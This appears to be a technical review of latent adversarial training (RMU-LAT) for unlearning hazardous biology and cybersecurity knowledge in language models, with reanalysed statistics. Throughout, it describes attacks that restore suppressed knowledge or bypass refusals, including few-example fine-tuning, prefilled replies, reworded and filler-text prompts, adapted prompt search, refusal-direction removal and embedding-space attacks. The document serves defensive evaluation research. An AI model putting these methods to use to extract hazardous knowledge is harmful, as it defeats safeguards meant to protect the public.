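In RMU-LAT, the adversary and the model optimize different losses, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the attacker raises the same loss that the model lowers. The adversary in RMU-LAT lowers the next-token loss, which depends on every layer up to the output. The model lowers the distance between an activation at one layer and a random vector, so its loss doesn't depend on later layers.

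Sheshadri and colleagues' other method for hazardous knowledge, GA-LAT, gives the adversary and the model directly opposed objectives. It is based on gradient ascent, which trains a model to give forget-set text a low probability. If the model assigns probability *p* to the correct next token, the adversary minimises −log *p* and the model minimises −log(1 − *p*). When the adversary raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.6, its own loss falls from 2.30 to 0.51, and the model's rises from 0.11 to 0.92.

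Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, also had the model and the adversary compete over the same prediction loss. They tried to remove knowledge about people such as Stephen King, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B scored 76.9 on this knowledge. An existing method that treats forget-set text as a bad answer lowered the score to 40.3, and adding the adversary lowered it to 15.5. The adversary also lowered the score on related knowledge that the model should have kept, from 75.1 with the existing method alone to 63.3.

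In RMU-LAT, by contrast, the perturbation that best restores the text is usually not the one that most increases the model's loss. In the example, the largest increase within a budget of 1 comes from moving the activation directly away from the target, by about (−0.53, −0.85), which raises the squared distance to 108.9, compared with 106 for the adversary's choice. The adversary can even lower the loss unintentionally. If (0, 1) were the best direction for restoring the text, the perturbed activation would be (1, 1) and the squared distance would drop to 74.

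RMU-LAT therefore doesn't have the guarantee that comes with a min-max problem. Even if the forget loss is small under the adversary's perturbation, another perturbation of the same size might still restore the text. The argument for the method is that distance from the random vector is a good proxy for how well the model can predict the text, because the later layers can predict little from activations that all lie near *c·u*.

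Keeping RMU's loss also has a practical advantage because it cannot fall below zero, whereas plain gradient ascent can keep lowering the probability of forget-set text without limit, which Yuan and colleagues note can make a model incoherent. But adding the adversary cancels RMU's memory savings, because the adversary has to run the text through the whole network and compute gradients back from the output at each step. The computation is still manageable for models of this size. Each of Sheshadri and colleagues' runs took less than 12 hours, and the unlearning runs needed only one high-end graphics processor.

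### The hypothesis behind attacking activations

Sheshadri and colleagues think that fine-tuning often suppresses an ability without removing it. A model represents concepts more abstractly in its activations than in its input, so an attack on the activations might reach a harmful mechanism that none of the tested prompts trigger. They hypothesise that training against such attacks makes the mechanism easier to remove.

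Casper and colleagues add that some activations cannot result from any real input. An adversary that perturbs activations can therefore produce every activation a prompt can, and others too, if its budget *ε* is large enough. If a real prompt moves the activations further than *ε*, as it may, resistance to smaller perturbations does not ensure resistance to that prompt.

It is also unclear how the adversary succeeds. It finds a separate perturbation for each text, and this perturbation could draw on knowledge in the later layers or simply write the right tokens into the activations. In the second case, the model is trained to resist something unrelated to its knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest universal perturbations, which have to work on many texts at once, and speculate that these would better target the mechanisms a model mainly relies on.

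Commenters on Jermyn's post raised a more basic objection, that training against an adversary could teach a model to arrange its internals to defeat that particular adversary while keeping the bad behaviour. Jermyn agreed that training pushes in this direction but hoped it would produce real robustness. RMU-LAT's design also limits how much it can remove because, like RMU, it leaves any hazardous knowledge stored in later layers in place.

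Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained with untargeted LAT. They expected its representation of refusal to be more dispersed but found it more concentrated.

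Some of the benefit may not require an optimised adversary. Yuan and colleagues found that even a small random perturbation improved unlearning. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random perturbations of the same size and usually found LAT better, but they did not study RMU. Sheshadri and colleagues' main comparison includes RMU and RMU-LAT but not RMU with random perturbations, so it can't separate the effect of the adversary from that of noise.

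The adversary in LAT changes only activations, so the hypothesis also doesn't address attackers who change the weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) later tested RMU-LAT separately against attacks on activations and attacks on weights in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

### Tuning difficulties

LAT is hard to set up. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the choice of layer, budget and dataset strongly affected the results.

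The attack's layer and budget have to be chosen together. When Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack one layer earlier in RMU-LAT, they had to reduce the budget because the adversary otherwise prevented the model from unlearning. RMU-LAT worked best with a single attack next to the RMU layer, whereas against jailbreaks and backdoors they usually got better results by perturbing several layers spread through the network, each with its own budget. They kept Li and colleagues' choice of RMU layer and trainable layers to keep the search manageable, so a wider search might find a better configuration.

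Yuan and colleagues found their own method similarly sensitive. Perturbations in early layers helped most, and those in deep layers added almost nothing. Perturbing the vectors that represent the input tokens did not help. Unlearning was also worse when the adversary took too few or too many steps.

It is hard to choose a budget on principle because a perturbation of a given length can be small in one direction and large in another. If a model's activations normally vary by about 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a perturbation of length 1 is minor in the first and very large in the second, but both are the same size under the budget. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that corrects for such differences and found no clear change in the results.

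Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar correction when they removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B. They gave the model a summary of the series and scored how much knowledge beyond the summary appeared in its text. Unlearning was weaker with the correction (a score of 0.119, compared with 0.039 without it), while MMLU accuracy was almost the same (44.0% and 43.9%). They had also switched to a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so the correction may not be the cause of the weaker unlearning.

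Training could also become unstable. Across their experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples and deal with calculations that returned invalid numbers. All the models they trained had fewer than 10 billion weights.

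## What gains did the first WMDP experiment report?

The claim that targeted LAT improves weapons-knowledge unlearning comes from one experiment on one small model, Zephyr-7B. Sheshadri and colleagues posted the paper online in July 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. They reported two gains over plain RMU. RMU-LAT lowered the model's WMDP scores to the level of guessing, and the scores stayed lower than plain RMU's after a short fine-tuning attack. The evidence for the first gain is fairly good. The second gain is within the noise for biology, and in both subjects nearly all of it existed before the attack.

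### The four methods

The experiment used the biology and cybersecurity forget sets that Li and colleagues built, with Wikitext as the retain set. Sheshadri's team applied RMU and gradient ascent separately to Zephyr-7B, each with and without targeted LAT. They ran every method three times with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so the spread between runs shows how much the scores vary by chance.

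Each evaluation used 1,000 questions. The forget sets are documents and WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, so a lower WMDP score means the unlearning carried over to a kind of task that wasn't in the forget sets.

The RMU baseline looks sound, since its scores of 31.9% on WMDP-Bio and 28.4% on WMDP-Cyber are close to the 31.2% and 28.2% in the original RMU paper. The team tuned the two methods unequally, keeping RMU's published settings but choosing the position of RMU-LAT's attack based on its results. If they made that choice using the same WMDP questions, RMU-LAT will look slightly better than it is.

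### Scores for RMU and RMU-LAT

The table gives percentages of correct answers. The figure after each ± is the standard error over the three runs (the standard deviation between runs divided by √3).

| | Original | RMU | RMU-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.9 | 59.2 ± 0.2 | 58.0 ± 0.4 |
| AGIEval | 39.5 | 35.8 ± 0.2 | 33.7 ± 0.6 |
| WMDP-Bio | 62.5 | 31.9 ± 2.7 | 25.0 ± 0.8 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 43.2 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 24.4 ± 0.8 |
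| WMDP-Bio after relearning | – | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 |
| WMDP-Cyber after relearning | – | 35.0 ± 1.2 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

On 1,000 questions, a random guesser would score within about 2.7 points of 25% in 95% of cases. Before relearning, both of RMU-LAT's scores fall in that range, while both of RMU's are above it. On this test, then, RMU reduced accuracy to about chance level only when the adversary was added.

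It also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the AGIEval score by 2.1. The total drop from the original model grew from 0.7 to 1.9 points on MMLU and from 3.7 to 5.8 on AGIEval. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, which is fair for MMLU but understates the drop on AGIEval.

The paper reports only overall scores for the WMDP models. Further damage to knowledge of virology and computer security, the subjects that plain RMU harms most, would barely change those scores. The paper also gives no MT-Bench ratings for these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether RMU-LAT affects ordinary conversation.

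### The relearning test

The attack was a very small fine-tuning run, which requires access to the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. The researchers randomly picked two examples from the relevant forget set and trained the unlearned model on them repeatedly. They measured WMDP accuracy at three checkpoints and kept the highest score.

Keeping the highest score favours the attacker, which is sensible for a security test. However, the highest of three noisy measurements tends to be above the true value. This probably has little effect on the comparison between methods, because the same rule applied to all of them.

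Two examples restored much of the lost accuracy. On WMDP-Bio, the RMU model rose from 31.9% to 50.3%, and the RMU-LAT model from 25.0% to 43.0%. RMU-LAT ended 7.3 points lower than RMU on biology and 4.0 points lower on cybersecurity, but an attacker would still get a model that scored 18 points above guessing on biology.

### A lower start, not a slower return

The cybersecurity scores show where the advantage came from. The recovered shares are:

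RMU: (35.0 − 28.4) ÷ (43.2 − 28.4) = 6.6 ÷ 14.8 = 45%

RMU-LAT: (31.0 − 24.4) ÷ (43.2 − 24.4) = 6.6 ÷ 18.8 = 35%

Both models regained 6.6 points of accuracy under attack. RMU-LAT regained a smaller share of its lost accuracy only because unlearning had removed more. Its accuracy was 4.0 points lower than the other model's both before and after the attack.

In biology, the two methods regained almost the same number of points after the attack, 18.4 for RMU and 18.0 for RMU-LAT. These were 60% and 48% of the points each had lost through unlearning. RMU-LAT ended 7.3 points lower than RMU, but it was already 6.9 points lower before the attack.

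The average scores show no sign that models with more deeply suppressed knowledge regain fewer points from the same attack. A smaller recovery might be expected because accuracy can't fall much below 25% however strong the suppression is, so some of the fine-tuning would go into undoing suppression that the test can't detect.

A lead that survives an attack is worth having, because an attacker cares about the final accuracy and not the number of points regained. But it remains unclear whether the adversary was needed to get that lead. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU made a similar trade without one. It gave up 1.8 points of MMLU to take 5.1 more points off WMDP-Bio than RMU did, compared with 1.2 and 6.9 points for RMU-LAT.

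The experiment lacks a comparison between RMU-LAT and a version of RMU also tuned to start at 25%. If that version regained about 18 points on biology, it would end near 43%, as RMU-LAT did, and the adversary would have added no protection against relearning. If it regained clearly more, the case for LAT would be much stronger.

### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Three runs per method are few, and the standard errors after relearning are large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple test for the difference between two models' scores:

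standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

z = difference ÷ standard error of the difference

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. A difference is usually called statistically significant when *z* is above 1.96. Miller uses the formula for uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions, but the arithmetic is the same for two independent sets of training runs.

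For biology after relearning, the standard error of the difference is √(5.8² + 7.4²) = √88.4 = 9.4 points. The difference is 7.3 points, so *z* is 0.78, far below the threshold. The 95% interval is 7.3 ± 18.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from RMU-LAT ending about 26 points lower than RMU to ending 11 points higher.

The next table applies the same calculation to every comparison between the two methods. Differences and standard errors are in percentage points.

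| RMU-LAT compared with RMU | Difference | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 6.9 lower | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 4.0 lower | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| WMDP-Bio after relearning | 7.3 lower | 9.4 | 0.8 |
| WMDP-Cyber after relearning | 4.0 lower | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 1.2 lower | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| AGIEval | 2.1 lower | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The threshold of 1.96 is too lenient because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The standard correction for two groups of three runs raises it to about 2.8. The initial gain on WMDP-Cyber and the loss on AGIEval exceed 2.8, while the initial gain on WMDP-Bio and the loss on MMLU fall just short. Neither gain after relearning exceeds even 1.96. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that LAT reduces general ability than that it helps against relearning.

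These errors also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which gives a score near 50% on 1,000 questions a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is small compared with the spread in the biology results but would somewhat weaken the cybersecurity comparison. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes part of this uncertainty when both models tend to miss the same questions, but requires each model's individual answers.

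The biology results varied widely after relearning, with standard deviations of 10 points for RMU and 13 for RMU-LAT, compared with about 5 and 1 before it (calculated by multiplying the standard errors by √3). The attack picks its two examples at random, and some pairs may bring back more knowledge than others. If so, an attacker could try several pairs and keep the best result, and the average over three runs would understate the danger.

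With a spread this large, an experiment would need about 40 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.3 points. This would be tedious but practical, because the runs are short by the standards of AI training.

Adding LAT to gradient ascent also lowered the scores after relearning, by 7.6 points on biology and 2.2 on cybersecurity. LAT therefore lowered the scores in all four comparisons, which is some further evidence in its favour. If LAT had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance one time in sixteen. They are probably not fully independent, since the RMU-LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released unlearned both subjects together, and a lucky run could improve both scores.

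### What the headline averages combine

The paper reports that relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% with it. Each figure averages results across two subjects and two methods, RMU and gradient ascent. The separate results below are calculated from the published scores.

| | WMDP-Bio, points regained | WMDP-Bio, recovered share | WMDP-Cyber, points regained | WMDP-Cyber, recovered share |
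|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.6 | 102% | 12.1 | 92% |
| GA-LAT | 28.5 | 80% | 10.4 | 76% |
| RMU | 18.4 | 60% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT | 18.0 | 48% | 6.6 | 35% |

Adding LAT to RMU reduced the average share from 52% to 42%. Adding it to gradient ascent reduced the share from 97% to 78%. The headline drop of about 15 percentage points is therefore larger than the drop of about 11 for RMU.

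The models trained with LAT regained an average of 15.9 points, and those trained without it regained 15.7. The improvement in the average recovered share therefore comes entirely from the LAT models' lower starting scores.

Gradient ascent gained more from LAT partly because it performed so poorly alone, cutting MMLU from 59.9% to 48.0% while still leaving WMDP-Bio at 37.4%. With LAT, the model kept more of its general capability (56.6% on MMLU) and less of its hazardous biology knowledge (26.9% on WMDP-Bio). This is the clearest improvement in the experiment. However, the researchers also mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into GA-LAT's training to stabilise it, and if plain gradient ascent was trained without them, they could account for some of the higher MMLU score.

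Even the improved version, GA-LAT, was a worse choice than plain RMU. After relearning, it scored 55.4% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 50.3% for RMU, and its MMLU score was 2.6 points lower.

### The researchers' verdict and the tests they left out

Sheshadri and colleagues found it "surprisingly easy for the unlearned models to re-learn the unwanted knowledge" and described current unlearning techniques as brittle. They did not present RMU-LAT as a solution to relearning, and they saw much room for improvement in resisting fine-tuning on a few examples.

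They also concluded that LAT reduces the sample efficiency of relearning, meaning that an attacker gains less from a given number of examples. The experiment supports this only in that final accuracy was lower on average. It used two examples throughout, so it can't show how many more an attacker would need against RMU-LAT to reach the same accuracy as against RMU.

Fine-tuning was the only attack used on the WMDP models, which had unlearned biology and cybersecurity. The same paper tested jailbreak prompts on models trained to refuse harmful requests and on models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, but not on the WMDP models. Changing the prompt can greatly raise an unlearned model's score. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with another method, ELM, scored 30.2% on WMDP-Bio with the normal wording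 and 55.1% with Hindi filler text added to the questions.

The experiment also left out embedding-space attacks, which Sheshadri and colleagues listed among the tools that future evaluations might use. This gap is notable because relearning changes the weights, so the experiment did not test even the general kind of attack that LAT trains a model to resist.

The fine-tuning was about as weak as such an attack can be. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they like on thousands of documents, or on harmless text that no filter would flag. In a later comparison on Llama-3-8B across six fine-tuning tasks, *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that LAT raised average robustness by only 0.03 over an unlearning method without such a defence.

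Finally, the experiment covered one model with about 7 billion weights, and no model tested in the paper had more than 10 billion. It remained unknown whether the adversary would bring a model the size of Yi-34B down to guessing, and how much doing so would weaken its general abilities.

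## Do the gains against jailbreak prompts carry over to unlearned knowledge?

LAT is best known for making models harder to jailbreak, but that benefit hasn't been shown for RMU-LAT. The jailbreak results come from models trained to refuse, which still contain the knowledge they refuse to give. The first WMDP experiment didn't test whether prompts can draw hazardous knowledge out of an RMU-LAT model. Later researchers found that RMU-LAT resists simple rewording, but so does plain RMU. The evidence that LAT adds protection against prompts after unlearning comes from other unlearning methods and harmless subjects.

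### The refusal experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then attacked them in several ways. In one automated jailbreak, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The researchers also used the gradient-based prompt search that Li and colleagues had tried on RMU, alone and combined with a long series of examples in the prompt.

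The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with MMLU accuracy in the last row. "Embedding" stands for training against embedding-space attacks.

| | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, refusal training | Llama-3, refusal + embedding + LAT | Llama-2, refusal training | Llama-2, refusal + embedding | Llama-2, refusal + embedding + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
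| Prefilled reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Prompt search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 21.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Prompt search with examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

On Llama-3-8B, embedding-space training and LAT together cut the success rate of automated rewriting from 14.3% to 3.3% and that of prefilling from 13.5% to 6.8%, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The drop for rewriting is smaller when measured from the original model's 8.9%, because refusal training alone had raised the rate to 14.3%.

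These results don't isolate LAT's contribution, since the researchers added LAT and embedding-space training together. The Llama-2 results come closer because they include a model with embedding-space training alone. That training gave the model most of its extra robustness, and adding LAT lowered the first three success rates by only another 0.5 to 1.4 points. With three runs per method, none of these differences is clearly larger than the noise. The model's MT-Bench rating also fell, from 6.2 to 5.9 out of 10. But no version had LAT without embedding-space training, so LAT might look more valuable if tested on its own.

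LAT's advantage in computation is clearer. The researchers compared it with R2D2, which trains a model against prompts found by automated search. Combining embedding-space training with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every attack in the table and used less than 1/700 of the computation.

The success rates depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used a grader based on GPT-4o. After reading the replies, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful might not have worked. A different automated grader put the success rate of rewriting against the original Llama-3-8B at 54.0% instead of 8.9%. The methods compared similarly under both graders, so the figures are better for ranking methods than for estimating risk. The researchers also manually found some prompts that still got past the Llama-3 model trained with LAT.

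Even for refusal, the benefit may not extend to attackers who can edit activations. Abbas and colleagues compared models trained with LAT, ordinary safety fine-tuning and embedding-space training. For each model, they computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes a model less likely to refuse. The direction from the LAT model made the most effective attack.

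All of these experiments measure whether a model withholds something it knows. An RMU-LAT model is meant to no longer have the knowledge, so a low jailbreak rate in these experiments is little evidence of how much an attacker could learn from it.

### Prompting for Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to prompting for unlearned knowledge in their experiment with the Harry Potter books. They began with a method that fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on versions of the books in which generic content replaces names and other telling details. Their own version also trained the model to predict the original text badly. They then added an adversary that perturbed the model's activations to make it predict the original text well.

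To measure what remained, they had the model continue passages related to the books and asked GPT-4 to grade each continuation. A detail unique to Harry Potter that was not already in the prompt counted as 1, and a detail typical of the series, such as wizards, counted as 0.2. The familiarity score is the average over all continuations. The table covers two versions of the experiment. The second used the corrected distance measure and the small set of added weights described earlier.

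| | Original model | First version, no LAT | First version, LAT | Second version, no LAT | Second version, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.533 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Spanish prompts | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Book summary in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| Book excerpt in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.083 |

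In the first version, LAT roughly halved familiarity under the jailbreak prompt, from 0.066 to 0.034. Switching from ordinary prompts to the jailbreak raised familiarity by 0.007 with LAT, compared with 0.024 without it. This differs from the WMDP relearning test, where RMU and RMU-LAT regained almost the same number of points. But the difference between the 0.007 and 0.024 increases is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence is weak.

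In the second version, the gain against the jailbreak almost disappeared (0.052 without LAT and 0.050 with it). LAT still lowered every score a little, but its benefit against prompts depended on the configuration.

The jailbreak was also a weak test. The researchers used a single prompt, and the original model revealed less in response to it than to ordinary prompts (0.463 compared with 0.533). The jailbreak recovered little from the unlearned model without LAT, so LAT had little room to improve the result. The most effective prompt against the models without LAT was a summary of the books. With that prompt, LAT lowered familiarity by two thirds in the first version and by less than a tenth in the second.

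### Rewording the weapons questions

Yeonwoo Jang and three colleagues tested RMU-LAT directly on weapons knowledge in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which compares eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio questions reworded in many ways. They turned questions into conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put irrelevant filler text in front of them. These attacks require only prompt access, although one way of marking the answers also requires the model's scores for the four answer letters.

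Their RMU-LAT model was a version of Llama-3-8B that Che and colleagues had trained and released. It scored 30.0% on the original questions and between 24.7% and 31.7% on ten reworded sets. The best rewording raised the score by 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,273 questions. The attack did work on the same base model unlearned with ELM, where Hindi filler raised the score from 32.5% to 54.7%.

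Plain RMU resisted rewording at least as well as RMU-LAT. On the same base model, it scored 27.3% on the original questions and between 25.1% and 29.9% on the reworded ones. The average over the ten reworded sets was 27.9% for RMU and 28.9% for RMU-LAT. RMU-LAT's resistance to rewording therefore can't be attributed to LAT.

Some of the resistance may also come from general damage to the model. A model that has become worse at reading questions will do badly on a poem about virology even if it knows about viruses. Jang and colleagues tested general ability with tinyMMLU, a subset of 100 MMLU questions, and concluded that RMU-LAT had lost some general ability while RMU had largely kept it. But RMU-LAT scored 50.1% and RMU scored 53.3%, and 100 questions are too few to separate those scores with confidence. If damage explains some of RMU-LAT's resistance, it may explain some of RMU's too. Representation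 rerouting, another method that changes a model's activations on hazardous text, also resisted rewording and scored 58.5% on tinyMMLU, so resistance doesn't require much damage.

### When the model doesn't give a letter

A model can score badly because it doesn't know the answer or because it doesn't give one. To tell these apart, Jang and colleagues marked answers in two ways. The first accepted the model's output only if the next token was A, B, C or D. The second, WMDP's usual method, took the highest-scoring letter as the answer, regardless of what the model wrote. They also trained probes, as Li and colleagues had.

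With plain RMU, Zephyr-7B gave answers in a valid format to only about 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those answers were correct. The original model answered 66.5% of all the questions correctly. If the questions with valid answers were typical, 40% accuracy corresponds to having the answers to 20% of the questions and guessing on the rest, compared with 55% for the original model.

This could suggest that RMU mainly stops the model from writing its answers down. The second way of marking speaks against that. On the original questions, the highest-scoring letter was right 39% of the time when the model gave a valid answer and 25% of the time when it didn't. Valid answers made up 37% of the total, which accounts for the overall score:

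0.37 × 39% + 0.63 × 25% ≈ 30%

Forcing the model to choose a letter thus recovers no knowledge on the questions where it writes gibberish. The format problem seems to result from the disrupted activations. RMU disrupts the model thoroughly on about two thirds of the questions, and on the remaining third it leaves some usable knowledge that an ordinary prompt can retrieve.

The probes again found almost nothing in the RMU model, and adding five worked examples to the prompt didn't help. Rewording gained at most 3.5 points on Zephyr-7B, about a tenth of the accuracy lost in unlearning. Jang and colleagues ran the format analysis and the probes on RMU and ELM but not on RMU-LAT, so their results don't show whether LAT turns the remaining valid answers into guesses.

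### Why prompt search gets stuck

Rewording is a mild attack because, unlike an automated prompt search, it doesn't adapt to the model. The search starts with arbitrary text attached to the question and computes how replacing each token would change a loss that is low when the model is likely to give the answer the attacker wants. It then tries the most promising replacements and repeats the process. The gradients that guide these choices require access to the model's weights, but the finished text works as an ordinary prompt.

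Dang and colleagues explain why this search fails on RMU models. In their account of the gibberish, a hazardous prompt can affect the output only through *ε*, the small error around the fixed target *c·u*. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to each token is therefore too close to zero to distinguish useful replacements from useless ones.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and replacing a token moves the original model's activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the attacker's loss rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the replacement lowers the loss by 3, and the search will pick it. After RMU with a target of (6, 8), the same replacement might move the activation from (6.01, 8) to (6, 8.01). The loss then falls by only 0.03, and changes elsewhere in the prompt can easily hide a drop that small.

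The argument has a gap, because a small error can still change quickly, so a small *ε* doesn't by itself guarantee a small gradient. Dang and colleagues also didn't run a new attack to check their account. They cite the earlier search by Li and colleagues, which covered two questions.

More importantly, the gradient describes only small changes around the current prompt. As long as the model treats the text as hazardous, every replacement looks equally useless. A prompt that kept the model from detecting the topic would leave the activations far from *c·u*, but the gradient does not point towards it, so the search can fail even when a successful prompt exists.

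### A prompt that worked

Such prompts do exist for plain RMU. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), researchers adapted the prompt search to look for text that stops the model from recognising hazardous material in the first place. They had full access to the model while searching. The text they found raised the WMDP-Bio score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9%. The original model scored 64.4%, so the recovered share is

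(53.9 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9) = 24.0 ÷ 34.5 = 70%

The researchers tuned the attack text on six questions, and it worked across the benchmark. Text that short can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions, and the attack changed no weights, so the answers must have come from the model. RMU's resistance to the standard search was therefore due as much to the search method as to the model.

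Łucki and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same topics, which allows a direct comparison with unlearning. The refusing model scored 27.9% on WMDP-Bio, slightly lower than the RMU model, even though the test takes the highest-scoring answer letter. The adapted search raised its score to 49.0%. On these two measures, the RMU model was no safer than the refusing model.

The two models differed internally. The researchers read answers off the models' intermediate layers and got correct answers to roughly half the questions from the refusing model but only 31.8% from the RMU model. As with probes, a result near chance shows that RMU has cleared the answer from the activations on an ordinary prompt, but a different prompt can bring it back.

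LAT might help against this attack, because the adversary in RMU-LAT can also interfere with the recognition of hazardous text. But Łucki and colleagues didn't test an RMU-LAT model, and a prompt may move the activations further than the adversary's budget allowed during training.

### A gain with a related method

The best evidence that latent perturbations can protect unlearned knowledge from prompts comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained models to forget facts about well-known people. Besides the training method described earlier, they built an automated attack that searches for text to add to a question. They ran the attack on ten versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained to forget a different person using negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats forget-set text as a bad answer.

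The attack raised the models' scores by up to 15.25%. It worked nearly as well when the researchers built the text using only the original model, without access to the unlearned one. A defence that relies on uninformative gradients may therefore fail, since an attacker can take gradients from another model. It is unclear whether text built this way would work against RMU, because a prompt that makes the original model answer may not stop an RMU model from detecting the topic.

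Yuan and colleagues then attacked models trained with the latent adversary, and found that the attack raised scores nearly twice as much in models trained without it. The models trained with the adversary also had much lower scores before the attack, so the adversary both removed more of the knowledge from ordinary answers and reduced how much the attack recovered. In the WMDP experiment, LAT removed more knowledge from ordinary answers but did not reduce how much relearning recovered.

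How much the adversary helps depends on the method it is added to. In the paper, presented at AAAI 2025, Yuan and colleagues report a headline improvement in unlearning of more than 53.5%, with a loss of less than 11.6% of related knowledge. The NPO-based versions come close to these figures. Compared with NPO alone, they lowered the score on unlearned facts by 50% to 62% and the score on related facts by 8% to 16%. With gradient ascent, the improvement ranged from 9% to 42%, and in the worst case the model lost 41% of the related knowledge that gradient ascent alone had left.

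That variation makes it hard to predict the effect on RMU, which Yuan and colleagues didn't test. In their method, unlike in RMU-LAT, the adversary and the model compete over the same loss. The subject matter also differs, since a few facts about one novelist are a much smaller target than the whole of hazardous biology, and a model can lose the neighbouring facts without a noticeable drop in its general ability.

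### Embedding-space attacks

An attacker with a copy of the model can use an embedding-space attack instead of searching for a prompt. Embedding-space attacks are closer than any prompt to the attacks that LAT uses in training, so they are a natural test of whether LAT has an advantage over plain RMU.

Embedding-space attacks are effective against some unlearned models. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) tested them on a version of Llama-2 that had unlearned Harry Potter without LAT, which had cut its accuracy on questions about the books from 34.5% to 3.6%. An embedding-space attack combined with more varied sampling of the model's replies produced correct answers to 38.2% of the questions. That figure is cumulative over several attempts, while the original model had one attempt per question, so it doesn't mean that the attacked model knew more than the original. In a separate experiment, the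 attack scored 30.9% on questions it had been tuned on and 28.6% on questions it had not, which suggests that it was drawing on the model's knowledge and not just forcing out particular answers.

No one appears to have reported that LAT improves on plain RMU against embedding-space attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't attack their Harry Potter or WMDP models this way. Che and colleagues included these attacks when they compared RMU and RMU-LAT on Llama-3-8B, but they don't claim that LAT helped against them.

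## What did a wider set of attacks recover from RMU-LAT?

Attacks that alter a model's activations or weights can restore most of the biology knowledge that RMU-LAT suppresses. Che and colleagues applied RMU-LAT to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran eleven attacks on the result. The most effective one restored 84% of the accuracy lost on WMDP-Bio, compared with 70% for plain RMU. RMU-LAT therefore did worse than RMU, the opposite of the Zephyr-7B result. The large recovery is strong evidence that RMU-LAT does not protect an open-weight model. The evidence that it is less robust than RMU is much weaker, because the comparison uses a single training run of each method.

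### Eight methods and eleven attacks

In a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Che and colleagues mainly studied how to evaluate models, and RMU-LAT was one of many test cases. Most evaluators search for prompts that bring out harmful abilities. The model may be capable of worse behaviour than they find, and they learn little from prompts about what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

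The researchers unlearned hazardous biology, but not cybersecurity, with eight methods. Besides RMU and RMU-LAT, these were:

- GradDiff, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set
- RepNoise, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise
- ELM, which trains the model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject
- representation rerouting (RR), which turns activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones
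- TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks
- PB&J, which applies projections to the activations

They saved eight checkpoints at even intervals during each training run. They also included one TAR model that its developers had already released, for a total of 65 models.

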